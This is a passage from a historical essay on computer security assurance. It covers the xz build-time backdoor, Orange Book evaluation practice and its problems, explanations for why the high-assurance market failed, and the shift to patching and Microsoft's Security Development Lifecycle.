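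The back door entered xz during the build, so a proof that the C code compressed and decompressed files correctly would have remained true. Rebuilding a package from the release archive would have reproduced the back door exactly, whereas building from the repository would have left the malicious code inactive in its test files. Distributors could have compared the archive with the repository, but archives routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra script did not look suspicious. To detect the script, they would have had to regenerate those files and check that they matched. Jia Tan could have evaded this check by also putting the script in the repository, but somebody would have been more likely to read it there.

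A smaller trusted computing base would also have helped. The remote login program, OpenSSH, doesn't need xz. Debian and Fedora had modified OpenSSH to notify the system's startup manager when it was ready, and the library they used for this also loaded xz. They could have sent the notification with a few lines of their own code, which would have closed the route this back door used to reach the login program.

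## How Orange Book evaluations ran and why they slowed

Few buyers could inspect an operating system's source code or build process, so under the Orange Book the government checked products for them. A manufacturer submitted a product, evaluators at the Computer Security Center (soon renamed the National Computer Security Center) examined it, and the Center published a grade. Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, about five a year. Many took so long that customers were already buying a newer version by the time the grade came out.

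### Why the Center graded commercial products

In the 1970s the Pentagon paid research contractors to build secure systems. Late in the decade Stephen Walker, by then in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the plan so that the government would publish criteria and computer companies would meet them in products they sold to everyone. Lipner could not establish what changed Walker's mind, but Schaefer describes a practical reason for the new policy. The Pentagon's special-purpose systems grew harder to maintain as manufacturers discontinued the hardware and developers left for other projects, until hardly anyone understood how they worked. A commercial product had a vendor to maintain it. Companies also objected less to having their products graded than to building to government specifications.

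In exchange, the Pentagon gave up the control that a contract would have given it over what was built. Computer companies built what they expected to sell, and the government was only one of their customers. The Center therefore had to give them a reason to seek a grade, so it did evaluations for free and let companies advertise the results.

### From proposal to listing

The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations* (1988) explains the procedure to companies. An applicant filed a certificate about foreign interests and sent a proposal containing a technical description, the class it sought, a financial report and evidence that a market existed. The Center chose products based on their usefulness to the government and whether it had evaluators available. It then signed a memorandum with the company, in which the company promised information about the product in return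 for security advice and protection of its trade secrets.

The evaluators first studied the design, mostly on paper. They wrote an initial report that assigned a provisional class, and a Technical Review Board checked that they had applied the criteria consistently. Formal evaluation began only when the product was ready to sell, and the company could not develop that release further. The team analysed the hardware, software and manuals, ran tests and, where the class required it, tried to break in. The Center then published a final report and added the product to its Evaluated Products List, which procurement officers could consult.

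By about 1998, preparing for an evaluation involved an examination of its own. The Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures* describes a visit in which about five evaluators spend seven to ten days deciding whether an evaluation can start. In the sample timetable, the company's developers explain the product for about three days, and the evaluators then spend two days on the design documents and one on the test documents.

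A grade applied only to the exact hardware and software listed. The 1988 guide warned that testing could not guarantee the absence of flaws and that a listing was neither an endorsement nor permission to use the product for secrets. The organisation running the computer needed separate approval for its installation.

### One grade for features and assurance

Schell's single rating scale for procurement officers bundled features with assurance, so a customer who wanted strong assurance also had to take mandatory access control. Security specialist Daniel Faigin (2013) considers this a failure of the scheme. Although multilevel security needs high assurance, he writes in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a system can need high assurance without multilevel security. The scale had no class for a bank that wanted a very reliable system without classification labels.

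The Orange Book also put some requirements in odd classes. Its authors wanted systems to support lists of people who may *not* open a file. Daniel Edwards argued that B1 should add little except labels, that B2 was hard enough already, that A1 should add only formal methods, and that C2 already had audit logs. The requirement went into B3 because of how much work the classes already demanded, so buyers couldn't tell from the class who needed the feature.

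When Multics was the only system with a B2 rating, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force ask for B2, on the grounds that a requirement only one product could meet was anticompetitive.

A single missing feature could also outweigh a great deal of assurance. KVM/370 would have received a D despite its verified design because it could not identify individual users. To get around this, its evaluators wanted to allow only one person on each operating system it ran. Schaefer still defends the rating scale, but he regrets that the Orange Book never stated which requirements its authors thought mattered most. He believes that doing so might have produced more A1 systems.

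IBM's RACF, the 1982 draft's example of a C2 product, had a similar problem. In 1984 it received C1 instead, a rating no other product ever received. Lipner recalls that discussions centred on object reuse, the requirement that a new file contain no data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought that enforcing this would slow the system too much, though a competing product, ACF2, enforced it and received C2. Schaefer, who presented the C1 certificate to IBM, blames the audit log, which IBM let customers switch off to improve performance. Both men are recalling events from decades earlier, and Lipner notes that the available documents contain no explanation. Both could be right, since either fault would have been enough to deny RACF a C2 rating.

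Unix would have had trouble too, because its file permissions distinguished only the owner, one group and everybody else, while C2 required access control down to a single named person. Schaefer thinks a Unix system aiming for B1 or B2 would have failed on this point unless it had very few users.

By then the authors had removed the examples from the criteria. Lipner thinks this mattered, because evaluators had to interpret the text without real systems to compare it with. Checking each example against the final wording might have shown the authors that the text required more than they intended, though keeping the examples would not have made RACF pass.

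### Interpretations and criteria creep

At C2, a manufacturer could choose to protect only a "defined subset" of the programs and files on a system. The Orange Book did not specify what rules applied when a program outside the subset tried to open a file inside it, or whether the system had to log the attempt. Schaefer reports that questions like this held up decisions for months at a time. Evaluators and companies also argued over whether a channel for messages between programs was a "named object" that needed access controls. They disagreed, too, about how far login and audit rules applied to operators who worked in the machine room and could pick up the printouts anyway.

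The rule about lists of excluded people also had a gap. If Alice has permission to open a file but belongs to a group that does not, the system needs a way to decide which entry takes precedence. The Orange Book overlooked this question, and as far as Schaefer knows, nobody ever settled it satisfactorily.

The evaluators began by asking the authors what they had meant. The authors often disagreed with one another, although they had seen no ambiguity while writing. They had not consulted contract lawyers, and the glossary was an afterthought. After August 1983 the Center's managers refused to reopen the wording while they were persuading the armed services and other agencies to adopt the criteria as a standard, so Schaefer and his colleagues had to defend text they knew was flawed.

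The evaluators therefore recorded their decisions and treated them like case law. Each interpretation went through rounds of proposal, review, comment and revision, which took from weeks to years. Meanwhile, a company might have to choose between two designs without knowing which would pass. A later ruling might overturn any advice the evaluators gave, and a wrong guess was very expensive to correct. By Schaefer's account, the rulings always seemed to add requirements rather than clarify existing ones, and they applied to evaluations already under way. People at the Center called this "criteria creep".

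Evaluators' inexperience slowed evaluations further. The Center and its contractors hired recent graduates, and companies complained that these evaluators knew less than the developers they were judging. Specialists who had built secure systems usually preferred building another to evaluating one. Delays also mostly hurt the company, so a cautious evaluator probably had little reason to hurry. At least twice, for an A1 product and a B2 product, Schaefer pressed senior managers to break a stalemate.

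Companies and evaluators argued about many of these questions in an online forum on the Center's own Multics computer, which collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. Lipner quotes one entry from March 1988 that defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The evaluators required one company to isolate the trusted computing base on a computer that did only administration, even though that computer ran no untrusted programs to isolate it from.

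The longest-running dispute was over documentation. At C2 and B1 the Orange Book required a user's guide, an administrator's guide, test documents and a small amount of design documentation: a statement of the system's approach to protection, a description of the interfaces between modules and, at B1, an informal security model. By the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding much fuller design documents, saying that they could not understand the systems otherwise. The 1988 guide applied this demand even to C1, describing design documentation as the sort of information a new developer would need to support the system. It also stated that a team unfamiliar with the system should be able to reach the right conclusion from the documents alone.

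The evaluators had good reason to ask for design documents, because a grade from people who do not understand a product is not very useful. But companies often had not kept such documents or had let them fall out of date, so they hired people to write them for the evaluators. The developers did not use these documents, which were written too late to guide the design, though they could still help evaluators find flaws.

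Some evaluations took so long that the hardware became obsolete and the company cancelled the project. For products that had only moved to a newer version, the Center created a ratings maintenance programme. Company staff trained in security checked each change and certified that it did no harm. The programme started with the lower classes, and during Schaefer's time at the Center nobody could agree on how to extend it to B2 and above.

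The Standard Mail Guard, which was built on Honeywell's LOCK design and passed email between classified and less classified networks, went into use without finishing its evaluation. Smith (2013), who worked on the guard, recalls in *TCSEC* that his team completed its proofs and tests but never the full A1 evaluation. The team had expected the National Security Agency to pay for the evaluation, but the agency was not prepared to. The software also did not transfer easily to newer hardware, and the agency did not want to repeat the work. The agency used the guard anyway because it accepted the team's argument that the system was secure.

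### "C2 by '92"

The Orange Book was written with the expectation that companies would start at C2, add labels to reach B1 and then do the serious work at B2 and above. Staff at the Center called B1 "training wheels" for mandatory access control. Lipner's counts show that few companies went beyond B1.

| Class | Completed evaluations, 1984–1998 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 1% |
| C2 | 32 | 42% |
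| B1 | 28 | 37% |
| B2 | 6 | 8% |
| B3 | 5 | 7% |
| A1 | 4 | 5% |

These are numbers of evaluations, which exceed the number of products because the Center evaluated successive versions of several products. Lipner says these repeat evaluations exaggerate the growth at B1 in particular. Two of the six B2 evaluations were of Secure Xenix. The counts also include some databases and network components. Smith found that very few products moved from one level of assurance to another.

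By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. The Center had meanwhile adopted a more modest goal, "C2 by '92". A national policy of July 1987 required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the Center hoped this demand would bring more companies into the evaluation program.

More companies did seek evaluations, but late. The Center had completed 30 of the 76 evaluations by the end of 1992, and it completed another 28 in 1994 and 1995. Evaluations took years, so the policy may still have prompted many of the later ones. Most major manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and Lipner says that government customers then found it hard to buy one that had not been. Passwords, audit logs and access controls on files became normal, though he leaves open whether companies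 would have added them anyway.

Faigin credits the campaign with some of the security in Windows NT, the ancestor of today's Windows. A veteran of the evaluation programme replied that the slogan gave customers no assurance through evaluated products, because most of those products were limited configurations that nobody could use in practice. But the veteran also thought the programme had greatly improved products across the industry, because engineers who had learned about security from the evaluators took that knowledge to new employers. These views are compatible because the campaign spread security features, which made up most of C2, but C2 required little assurance, and the Center received no new candidates for B2 and above after the change of emphasis.

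### Windows NT's C2 rating

Windows NT received its first C2 rating in 1995. GCN's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reported that the evaluators tested it on two Compaq computers with their floppy drives disabled. Anyone who could start the computer from a floppy disk could load another operating system that ignored NT's permissions and read the files directly. The National Security Agency told the newspaper that no system could receive C2 unless it and its hardware prevented unauthorised starts from a floppy. NT met that condition on the test machines, but not on an ordinary office computer with a working drive.

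The rating did not cover networking either. *C2 Security*, part of Microsoft's NT 4.0 documentation, says the evaluation covered the base operating system and that the networking component was still being evaluated separately. Many customers bought NT to share files and printers over a network, so the rating did not apply to the system as they used it.

None of this broke the Center's rules, which limited a grade to the listed configuration. But the Center had designed the grades for people who could not judge technical details, and those people saw "C2" in an advertisement without the conditions in the final report. When GCN asked one person about the floppy-drive weakness, he replied that the agency had "just certified Windows NT as a C2 system". Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* explains that no operating system is C2 certified, because certification applies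 to a particular installation, including its hardware and surroundings.

Microsoft later closed the larger gap by submitting a networked configuration of NT 4.0. According to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999), that version received its C2 rating on 2 December 1999. It had been on sale since 1996, and Windows 2000 replaced it less than three months after the rating. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* specifies NT 4.0 with Service Pack 6a and one additional security patch, so a customer who installed the next patch was, strictly speaking, no longer running the system the Center had evaluated.

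## Competing explanations for the failure of the high-assurance market

By the time Windows NT had its C2 rating, hardly any company was trying to sell a new system in the Orange Book's upper classes. Most companies that had built one had cancelled it, given it away or stopped paying for proofs. The people involved disagree about the cause. Some blame the customers, some blame how the government ran the programme, and others think the Orange Book required a kind of security that few organisations needed.

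### Digital's VAX kernel

The best-documented failure is the security kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation built for its VAX minicomputers. The kernel divided one VAX into several virtual machines, so a customer could run ordinary Digital operating systems side by side at different classification levels. Digital conceived the project in 1981, and a feasibility study the next year favoured going ahead. A research prototype was running by 1984. Full field testing outside the company began only in late 1989, and Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

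The kernel seems to have worked. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote engineers who considered it "capable of receiving an A1 rating" and called the field test highly successful. The rating was still a prediction because the team had not finished the formal specification. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the kernel because he thought too few people would buy it, although some of his colleagues disagreed.

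Lipner gave several reasons. The kernel ran on a VAX model near the end of its life, which was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. The team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, to save time, and potential users complained. Digital was also about to offer a secure time-sharing system after most customers had moved to workstations. The company had plans to address these problems, but Lipner could not convince himself that sales would ever cover the cost. The engineers added that export controls would probably have blocked many foreign sales.

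Supporters of almost every rival explanation can therefore cite the VAX kernel as evidence. Lipner also has a stake in the question, because he made the decision and later wrote a history that emphasises weak demand. But he did not start out as a sceptic, and in 1982 he published a paper on how businesses could use mandatory access controls.

### What SCOMP's customers would pay for

Honeywell's SCOMP is a better test of demand because it reached the market with the highest rating, A1. It had that rating by 1985 and had no A1 competitor for the rest of the decade. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even.

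When Honeywell reworked SCOMP for newer hardware, it had to decide whether to repeat the formal work. According to Bonneau, MacKenzie and Pottinger's source on SCOMP, the marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at most 5 percent larger than the market for a B3 system. On a base of 30 machines, that is one or two more. Honeywell therefore did no more formal work and aimed for B3. Because A1 added almost no features to B3, the estimate is the closest thing available to a market valuation of the proof itself.

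The cost side is available for LOCK, Honeywell's later project. Time records from 1987 to 1992 indicate that the formal work for A1 added about 58 percent to the development cost of the security-critical software. If the same percentage applied to the new SCOMP, the proof would have paid for itself only if

0.05 × *M* > 0.58 × *C*,

where *C* is what the security-critical software would cost to develop without the formal work, and *M* is what sales of a B3 version would earn before subtracting development costs. *M* would have to be nearly 12 times *C*. The calculation is rough, because Honeywell might have reused some of the old proofs and because a marketing estimate is not a sale. Still, for a product that earned only enough to cover *C*, the marketing staff would have had to be wrong by a factor of about 12 before the proof made commercial sense.

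### Too little demand

Lipner attributes the shortage of systems at B2 and above mainly to limited demand, including from the government. If he is right, a high-assurance product should sell badly even after it is finished and rated, as SCOMP did. IBM had a similar experience with a version of the Xenix operating system that it designed for B2 in the mid-1980s. It gave the product to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting company founded by Stephen Walker, rather than keep marketing it. The product ran on a PC, so a dying type of computer does not explain its failure.

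The Orange Book had expected businesses to want mandatory controls too. Lipner writes that by 1990 it was evident that commercial customers did not need them and would not use them. Schell recalls that General Motors used the mandatory controls in Multics, and he understood that Ford did as well, but two companies were too few to support an industry. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) also says that multilevel security stayed out of commercial products because development costs were high and the user community was small.

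Weak demand still needs explaining, because Anderson's panel had estimated that the Air Force alone was wasting $100 million a year without multilevel systems. A customer losing that much should have bought more than a few SCOMPs. The panel may have overestimated the waste, or the offices that bought computers may not have been the ones that would save the money. The products also probably did not meet the need. SCOMP was a minicomputer with its own small operating system, and could not simply replace the mainframes on which the panel had based its estimate.

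Buyers may also have been unable to tell secure products from insecure ones. If a system costs more because its maker spent years on assurance, buyers who cannot see the difference will choose a cheaper one, and makers will stop investing in assurance. The Orange Book's grades were supposed to prevent this. Walker said that program managers did not understand what went into a B2 system but knew what to do with the grade. SCOMP's customers could see its grade, yet Honeywell's staff expected very few of them to care about the step from B3 to A1. Buyers' ignorance therefore explains little about the top of the scale, though it may explain more about the lower classes, where grades turned out to be a poor guide to security. According to Lipner, people who searched commercial products for vulnerabilities in the late 1990s showed that evaluated products held up no better under attack than unevaluated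 ones.

### A government that did not buy what it asked for

Another explanation is that the government did need secure systems but failed to insist on them. Bonneau described requests for proposals that implied strong security requirements, which officials later waived or weakened. "Things never really materialized like people expected," he told MacKenzie and Pottinger. The National Security Agency also declined to repeat the A1 work on LOCK for newer hardware. Smith says the agency worked on SELinux instead and "flushed formal assurance down the toilet", since SELinux came with no proof about Linux as a whole.

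Schell dates the government's retreat to the 1970s. He recalls that when he proposed a security kernel for Multics, the Pentagon's research directorate replied that it would not be useful even if it succeeded. The directorate removed his programme from the budget every year, and he found money for it elsewhere. Schell was not a neutral witness, but in the remark he quotes, the directorate questioned whether the kernel would be useful, not whether it would work.

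If weak purchasing was the problem, a firm rule should have created a market. The "C2 by '92" policy partly tested this, and most large manufacturers did have their standard products evaluated at C2. Nobody issued a comparable rule for B2 or above, so the government probably could have gotten more high-assurance products by requiring them. Those products may not have been worth the price, however, and an official who waived a requirement may have been choosing a faster and cheaper computer over the only one that complied.

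The end of the Cold War made these choices harder, because falling defence budgets favoured ordinary commercial products. But it cannot have started the decline, because SCOMP had already been selling badly for years and Digital gave up on the VAX kernel before the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Late products and small sales

MacKenzie and Pottinger emphasise a vicious circle. Building a demonstrably secure system and getting it through evaluation took years, so the product was expensive and out of date when it went on sale. Procurement officers then chose something newer and cheaper. With few sales, each remaining customer had to pay a larger share of the development cost, which drove more of them away.

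Suppose that a secure system costs $30 million to develop. With 30 customers, each has to pay $1 million on top of the cost of the machine. If that puts off ten of them, the other 20 have to pay $1.5 million each, and some of those will leave too. With 3,000 customers, each would have paid only $10,000 extra, which few would have noticed on the bill for a large computer. The circle therefore shrinks a market only if it is already small.

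The cases also suggest that building the systems took at least as long as evaluating them. Digital took about eight years to bring the VAX kernel from idea to full field test, and cancelled it before the Center had issued a rating. Some of that time went into specifications and documents that only A1 required, so the criteria, though not the evaluators, caused part of the delay. Evaluation took a larger share of the time for Blacker, at five of the seven years between the start of the project and its A1 rating. But the Pentagon was Blacker's customer from the start, so the project could survive a delay that would have ruined a commercial product.

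This account explains IBM's Xenix less well. IBM stopped marketing the system and left its evaluation to Trusted Information Systems, which later took it through two B2 evaluations. A long wait for a rating may have discouraged IBM, but a company of that size could have waited if it had expected many customers once the system was rated.

### Export controls and the NSA's two jobs

The State Department restricted foreign sales of operating systems at B3 and A1. Digital's engineers called these controls "extremely onerous" and expected them to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies. The government did not want foreigners to examine the systems in detail, and it worried that an adversary with secure computers would be harder to spy on. These were reasonable concerns for an intelligence service, but the controls deprived manufacturers of customers they badly needed. Canada, Britain, France,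 Germany and the Netherlands all set up organisations like the Center, which suggests that at least some of their agencies would have been interested in buying these systems.

Nobody can count the sales lost to export controls. But if the controls had been the main problem, products below B3 should have done much better, because the rules that Digital complained about did not apply to them. IBM's Xenix was designed for B2, and IBM gave it away. Multics had a B2 rating when its owner cancelled it. SCOMP could be sold across the US government but found fewer than 30 buyers. Export controls did hurt Digital, and they may have swayed an uncertain decision, but they do not explain the weak domestic market.

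They were one sign of a conflict inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which both collected foreign intelligence and ran the Computer Security Center. Walker had tried to avoid this arrangement. In August 1980 he told the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, that he wanted to put the centre in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. Inman pounded his desk and threatened to go to the President to stop it. He then offered to support a centre inside the NSA, and Walker accepted on condition that it stay separate from the branch that protected government communications.

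MacKenzie and Pottinger describe how the Center lost this independence. A 1985 reorganisation merged the agency's computer security and communications security work, and in 1990 the Center's research and evaluation staff became part of the merged organisation. Communications security specialists worked in secret, while computer security specialists published their methods and wanted outsiders to look for mistakes. The Blacker team, for example, tried to keep its formal specifications at the lowest possible classification so that more people could review them.

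The upper evaluation classes may have lost some of their advocates in the reorganisations. But the Center still completed more than half of all its evaluations after 1992, and the reorganisations came too late to explain SCOMP's early sales. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of the C2 policy, which appeared in 1987, between the two reorganisations.

Being part of an intelligence agency also limited the Center's civilian market. The government renamed it the *National* Computer Security Center in 1985, partly to bring in civilian agencies and businesses. Civil libertarians objected to a larger role for the National Security Agency, and opposition in Congress forced the government to drop the most controversial parts of the plan.

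### The wrong policy for commerce

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT who had worked on the Multics kernel, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that the Orange Book solved the wrong problem for businesses. Their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, says companies care less about who reads their data than about fraud and error.

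Suppose that a clerk invents a supplier and pays it from the company's accounts. The Bell-LaPadula rules do not stop her. She has permission to use the ledger, the ledger and her programs are at the same level, and no information moves from a higher level to a lower one. Clark and Wilson proposed two controls that accountants had long used on paper:

- *Well-formed transactions.* The clerk cannot edit the ledger directly. She has to use approved programs, such as one that records every payment as both a debit and a credit so that the books still balance.
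- *Separation of duty.* Different people handle different steps, so that one person cannot complete a fraud alone.

To enforce these controls, the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data:

| Person | Program | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | enter an order | orders |
| Ben | record a delivery | deliveries |
| Carla | approve a payment | orders, deliveries, ledger |

If the payment program requires a matching order and delivery, employees can pay an invented supplier only if all three cooperate. This safeguard does not use classification levels.

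A kernel could enforce such a list, and a mathematician could prove that it does. But the company also depends on the payment program to check the right things and on a manager not to give Ann all three permissions, and a proof about the kernel covers neither. Proof would therefore have covered less of what worried a bank than of what worried the Air Force.

If this explanation is right, businesses would have bought high-assurance systems that enforced the right policy. They never had the chance under the Orange Book, because every class that offered strong assurance also required labels. However, MacKenzie and Pottinger report that civilian agencies and companies expected less capable attackers than the military faced, wanted the features of the C classes, and were not greatly concerned that those classes offered only modest assurance. Even an A1 system designed for accounting might therefore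 have sold as badly as SCOMP.

The policy also caused trouble for its intended users. Schaefer worked with ADEPT-50, an early multilevel time-sharing system, at a Pentagon command centre during the Vietnam War. The system gave each new or modified file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, and restricted access to people who had permission for every file opened so far. If an officer opened one file shared with Smith and Jones and another shared with Jones and Brown, only he and Jones could read a memo he then wrote. Opening a third file before writing it could easily exclude Jones too. Officers sometimes could not reopen their own files after closing them. The Military Message Experiment later ran into similar difficulties with the Bell-LaPadula model. Even so, the military kept using ADEPT-50 well into the 1970s, presumably because it had no better way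 to share the machine.

Bell and LaPadula may not have wanted their model to become a national requirement. A contributor to an internet history mailing list recalled in 2026, in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, that both men disclaimed responsibility for that decision and had meant the model as a start on learning to reason about programs and specifications. The recollection is second-hand and decades old, but it fits Bell's published reply to McLean, in which he complained that people expected too much of the model.

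### The end of the shared computer

The Orange Book mainly addressed the problem of many users sharing one machine. By the late 1980s, offices were buying each person a computer and networking the machines. In *The Orange Book Is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria?*, Rothke (2001) argued that client-server computing, in which desktop machines request data from central ones, had doomed criteria designed for stand-alone systems. Lipner made the same point about the VAX kernel in his remark about workstations.

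Cheap computers also made it more attractive to use separate machines for secret and other work, an old workaround for the lack of multilevel security. Anderson's panel had counted duplicate machines among the costs that multilevel security would save. When a machine cost millions of dollars, avoiding a second one could pay for a lot of verification, but the saving was much smaller once an analyst could have two inexpensive ones. The analyst still had to move information between them, so there was some demand for devices that guarded the connection, such as the Standard Mail Guard.

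This explanation accounts well for the VAX kernel and the fate of Multics, but less well for Secure Xenix, which ran on the kind of computer that was replacing theirs. Networks also created new security problems at least as serious as the old ones. One would expect a healthy high-assurance industry to have taken up these problems, just as time-sharing companies moved into other businesses. Blacker's designers did take up network security, but under a government contract.

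### Whether proof itself failed

The explanations attribute the market's failure to different causes. The last column of the table gives an experiment or policy change that would have helped to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | Where the fault lay | What would have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little demand | Customers | A graded system on current hardware at close to the ordinary price |
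| Government did not buy what it asked for | Customers | A rule requiring B2 or above, enforced like the C2 policy |
| Slow development and evaluation | Proof and managers | Two similar systems, one graded in months and the other in years |
| Export controls | Managers | Licences to sell A1 systems to NATO governments |
| Reorganisations at the NSA | Managers | An independent centre at the Bureau of Standards |
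| Wrong policy for commerce | The criteria | A high-assurance system for banks, without classification labels |
| Workstations and networks | The type of product | An A1 workstation or file server |
| Proof cost more than it was worth | Proof | The same system on sale with and without the proof |

Honeywell came closest to running one of these tests when it compared the markets for A1 and B3, and the result was very unfavourable to formal verification. The evidence as a whole favours weak demand as the main cause. SCOMP and Secure Xenix were both completed but found few buyers, and weak demand can explain both cases without export controls or a reorganisation. Slow development then shrank an already small market, and the move to workstations removed much of the reason to buy a secure time-sharing system. Banks did not make up for the weak demand because the systems were a poor match for commercial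 needs.

Formal proof was partly responsible for the failure of the products that depended on it, because it required scarce specialists and a great deal of time in a business where a two-year-old computer was already losing customers. None of the companies withdrew a product because somebody had found a flaw in a proof, and Bell (2005), in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, maintained that the security principles behind the early work still held. Some customers also had reason to hesitate. Cryptosmith notes that multilevel systems rarely provided as much security as their most demanding military and intelligence users wanted, even after all the special analysis and testing.

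The most useful missing evidence is a record of how A1 and B3 systems held up against skilled attackers over several years of ordinary use. If the A1 systems clearly did better, the buyers who refused to pay for them made a mistake, but with fewer than 30 SCOMPs in the field and the VAX kernel cancelled, there were too few machines to find out.

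## Patching and secure development as the practice that won

Companies that did without proof settled on a better organised version of penetrate and patch, the method Schell had rejected, to deal with attackers. Outsiders report flaws, vendors ship fixes on a schedule, and since the early 2000s the larger vendors have also tried to avoid flaws while writing the software. Steven Lipner, who had cancelled Digital's A1 kernel, created the best-known programme for doing this at Microsoft.

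### How a flaw gets fixed

Researchers who find a flaw normally report it privately to the vendor, or to the maintainers if the software is open source. By convention, they publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes early. The flaw gets a number, called a CVE, in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

Many vendors release patches on fixed dates. Microsoft uses the second Tuesday of each month, which lets administrators plan when to test and install them. Testing matters because patches can cause problems of their own. According to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), an April update for Windows Server could make the servers that manage a company's logins restart repeatedly. But systems remain vulnerable while administrators test a patch, and attackers can study the patch to learn what it fixed.

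Vendors also search for flaws themselves, often by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records the crashes. Better fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches and make variations on any input that reaches a new part. Fuzzing takes little effort and finds mistakes that no programmer thought to test for, but it tries only a sample of the possible inputs. If a program fails only when a 32-bit number in a file has one particular value, a fuzzer choosing values at random has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the failure on each attempt.

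### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft to make security a priority. The threat had changed since the Orange Book. Lipner (2010) wrote in *The Security Development Lifecycle* that security was about insiders through the 1980s. A worm on the internet, however, could attack any connected machine. Dark Reading's *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up* reports that Lipner once believed computer security could be provably solved and later admitted that this was naive.

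Microsoft tried out parts of the new process on Windows Server 2003 and made it mandatory across the company in 2004. Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* describes the main steps:

1. During design, the team writes a threat model, which sets out what an attacker might want, how he could reach it and what should stop him.
2. During programming, tools scan the source code for known kinds of mistakes without running it.
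3. Before release, the team holds a "security push", a period devoted to reviewing the code and testing its security.
4. A separate team carries out a Final Security Review, and the product cannot ship without it.

The final review resembles an Orange Book evaluation, but it takes place inside the company and covers the version that customers will buy. The process also separates assurance from features, which the Orange Book had combined. A product team can leave out classification labels and build whatever its customers want, but it still has to follow the steps. The process gives up any claim that the result is free of flaws.

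Microsoft therefore set a second goal, which its *Security Series #2* calls limiting the severity of exploits. For example, a compiler can place a secret value next to a return address and make the program stop if an overflow changes that value. The operating system can also load programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker does not know where their code and data are. These defences give programs in C some of the protection that Multics got from its hardware and PL/I. The flaw remains, but an attacker who exploits it may manage only to crash the program.

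Microsoft counted 63 percent fewer critical or important flaws in Windows Server 2003 than in Windows 2000 over each product's first year. The figure deserves some caution because Microsoft also rated the severity of the flaws, and because the count includes only flaws that people found. But more people were probably looking by 2003, which would make the comparison unfair to the newer product. The improvement looks real, though attackers still had more than a third as many of these flaws to exploit as in Windows 2000.

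### Whether flaws run out

Patching makes software safer only if it removes flaws faster than programmers add them. Suppose that programmers add *a* flaws a year and that people find and fix a fraction *f* of the existing ones. The pool stops changing when additions equal removals, so it settles at

*N* = *a* / *f*.

If software gains 100 new flaws a year and a quarter of its flaws are removed annually, the total stays at about 400. A vendor can reduce that total by adding fewer flaws or removing them faster, but if neither rate changes, patching only offsets the new flaws. If *f*, the fraction removed each year, is close to zero because there are so many flaws, fixing individual ones makes little difference.

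In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that this last possibility was a live one. He considered somebody who finds a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting leads to a patch, but also to attacks on everyone who has not installed it. Call the damage from those attacks *C*<sub>pub</sub>, and call the extra damage while only a few attackers know about the flaw *C*<sub>priv</sub>. If an attacker would otherwise find the same flaw with probability *p*, reporting reduces the expected damage only when

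*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

When there are very many flaws, two people seldom find the same one, so *p* is small and reporting does harm.

Rescorla searched a US government database for signs that the number of undiscovered flaws in software shrinks over time. He tracked how many flaws people found in each quarter after release in Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a statistically significant decline. He also grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, and only the 1999 group clearly declined. Combining all 1,391 usable flaws produced a downward curve, with a half-life of about 2.8 years on his fitted figures, but he warned that the combined data exaggerated the decline. Even on that curve, an attacker would have only about a 22 percent chance of finding a particular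 flaw within a year. At that rate, for software with one year of use left, *C*<sub>priv</sub> would have to be about three and a half times *C*<sub>pub</sub> to justify reporting.

Rescorla's data were consistent with a constant rate of discovery but did not establish one. Three of his four systems had downward slopes, and with so few flaws per system, his tests could easily have missed a moderate decline. The database also listed affected versions unreliably, so he often had to guess when a flaw first appeared.

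Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter used better data on one system, OpenBSD, a version of Unix whose developers had long made security their priority. They traced each flaw through the project's complete record of changes to find when it had entered the code. Over seven and a half years and fifteen releases they counted 140 flaws, 87 of which were already present in the first release they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. The fall was slow, and finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years. Using a statistical model, they estimated that about a third of the old flaws were still there at the end.

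The total fell much less, because new code brought new flaws. By Ozment and Schechter's count, the developers fixed 73 flaws during the first seven releases, 55 from the original code and 18 from later additions. During the last seven they fixed 60, with 29 from the original code and 31 from later additions.

Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws, and reports would also have fallen if researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD's old code. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine. They found that both became safer with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. Patching had made old code safer, at least in these two well-maintained projects, but had done little to prevent new flaws.

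### Memory-safe languages

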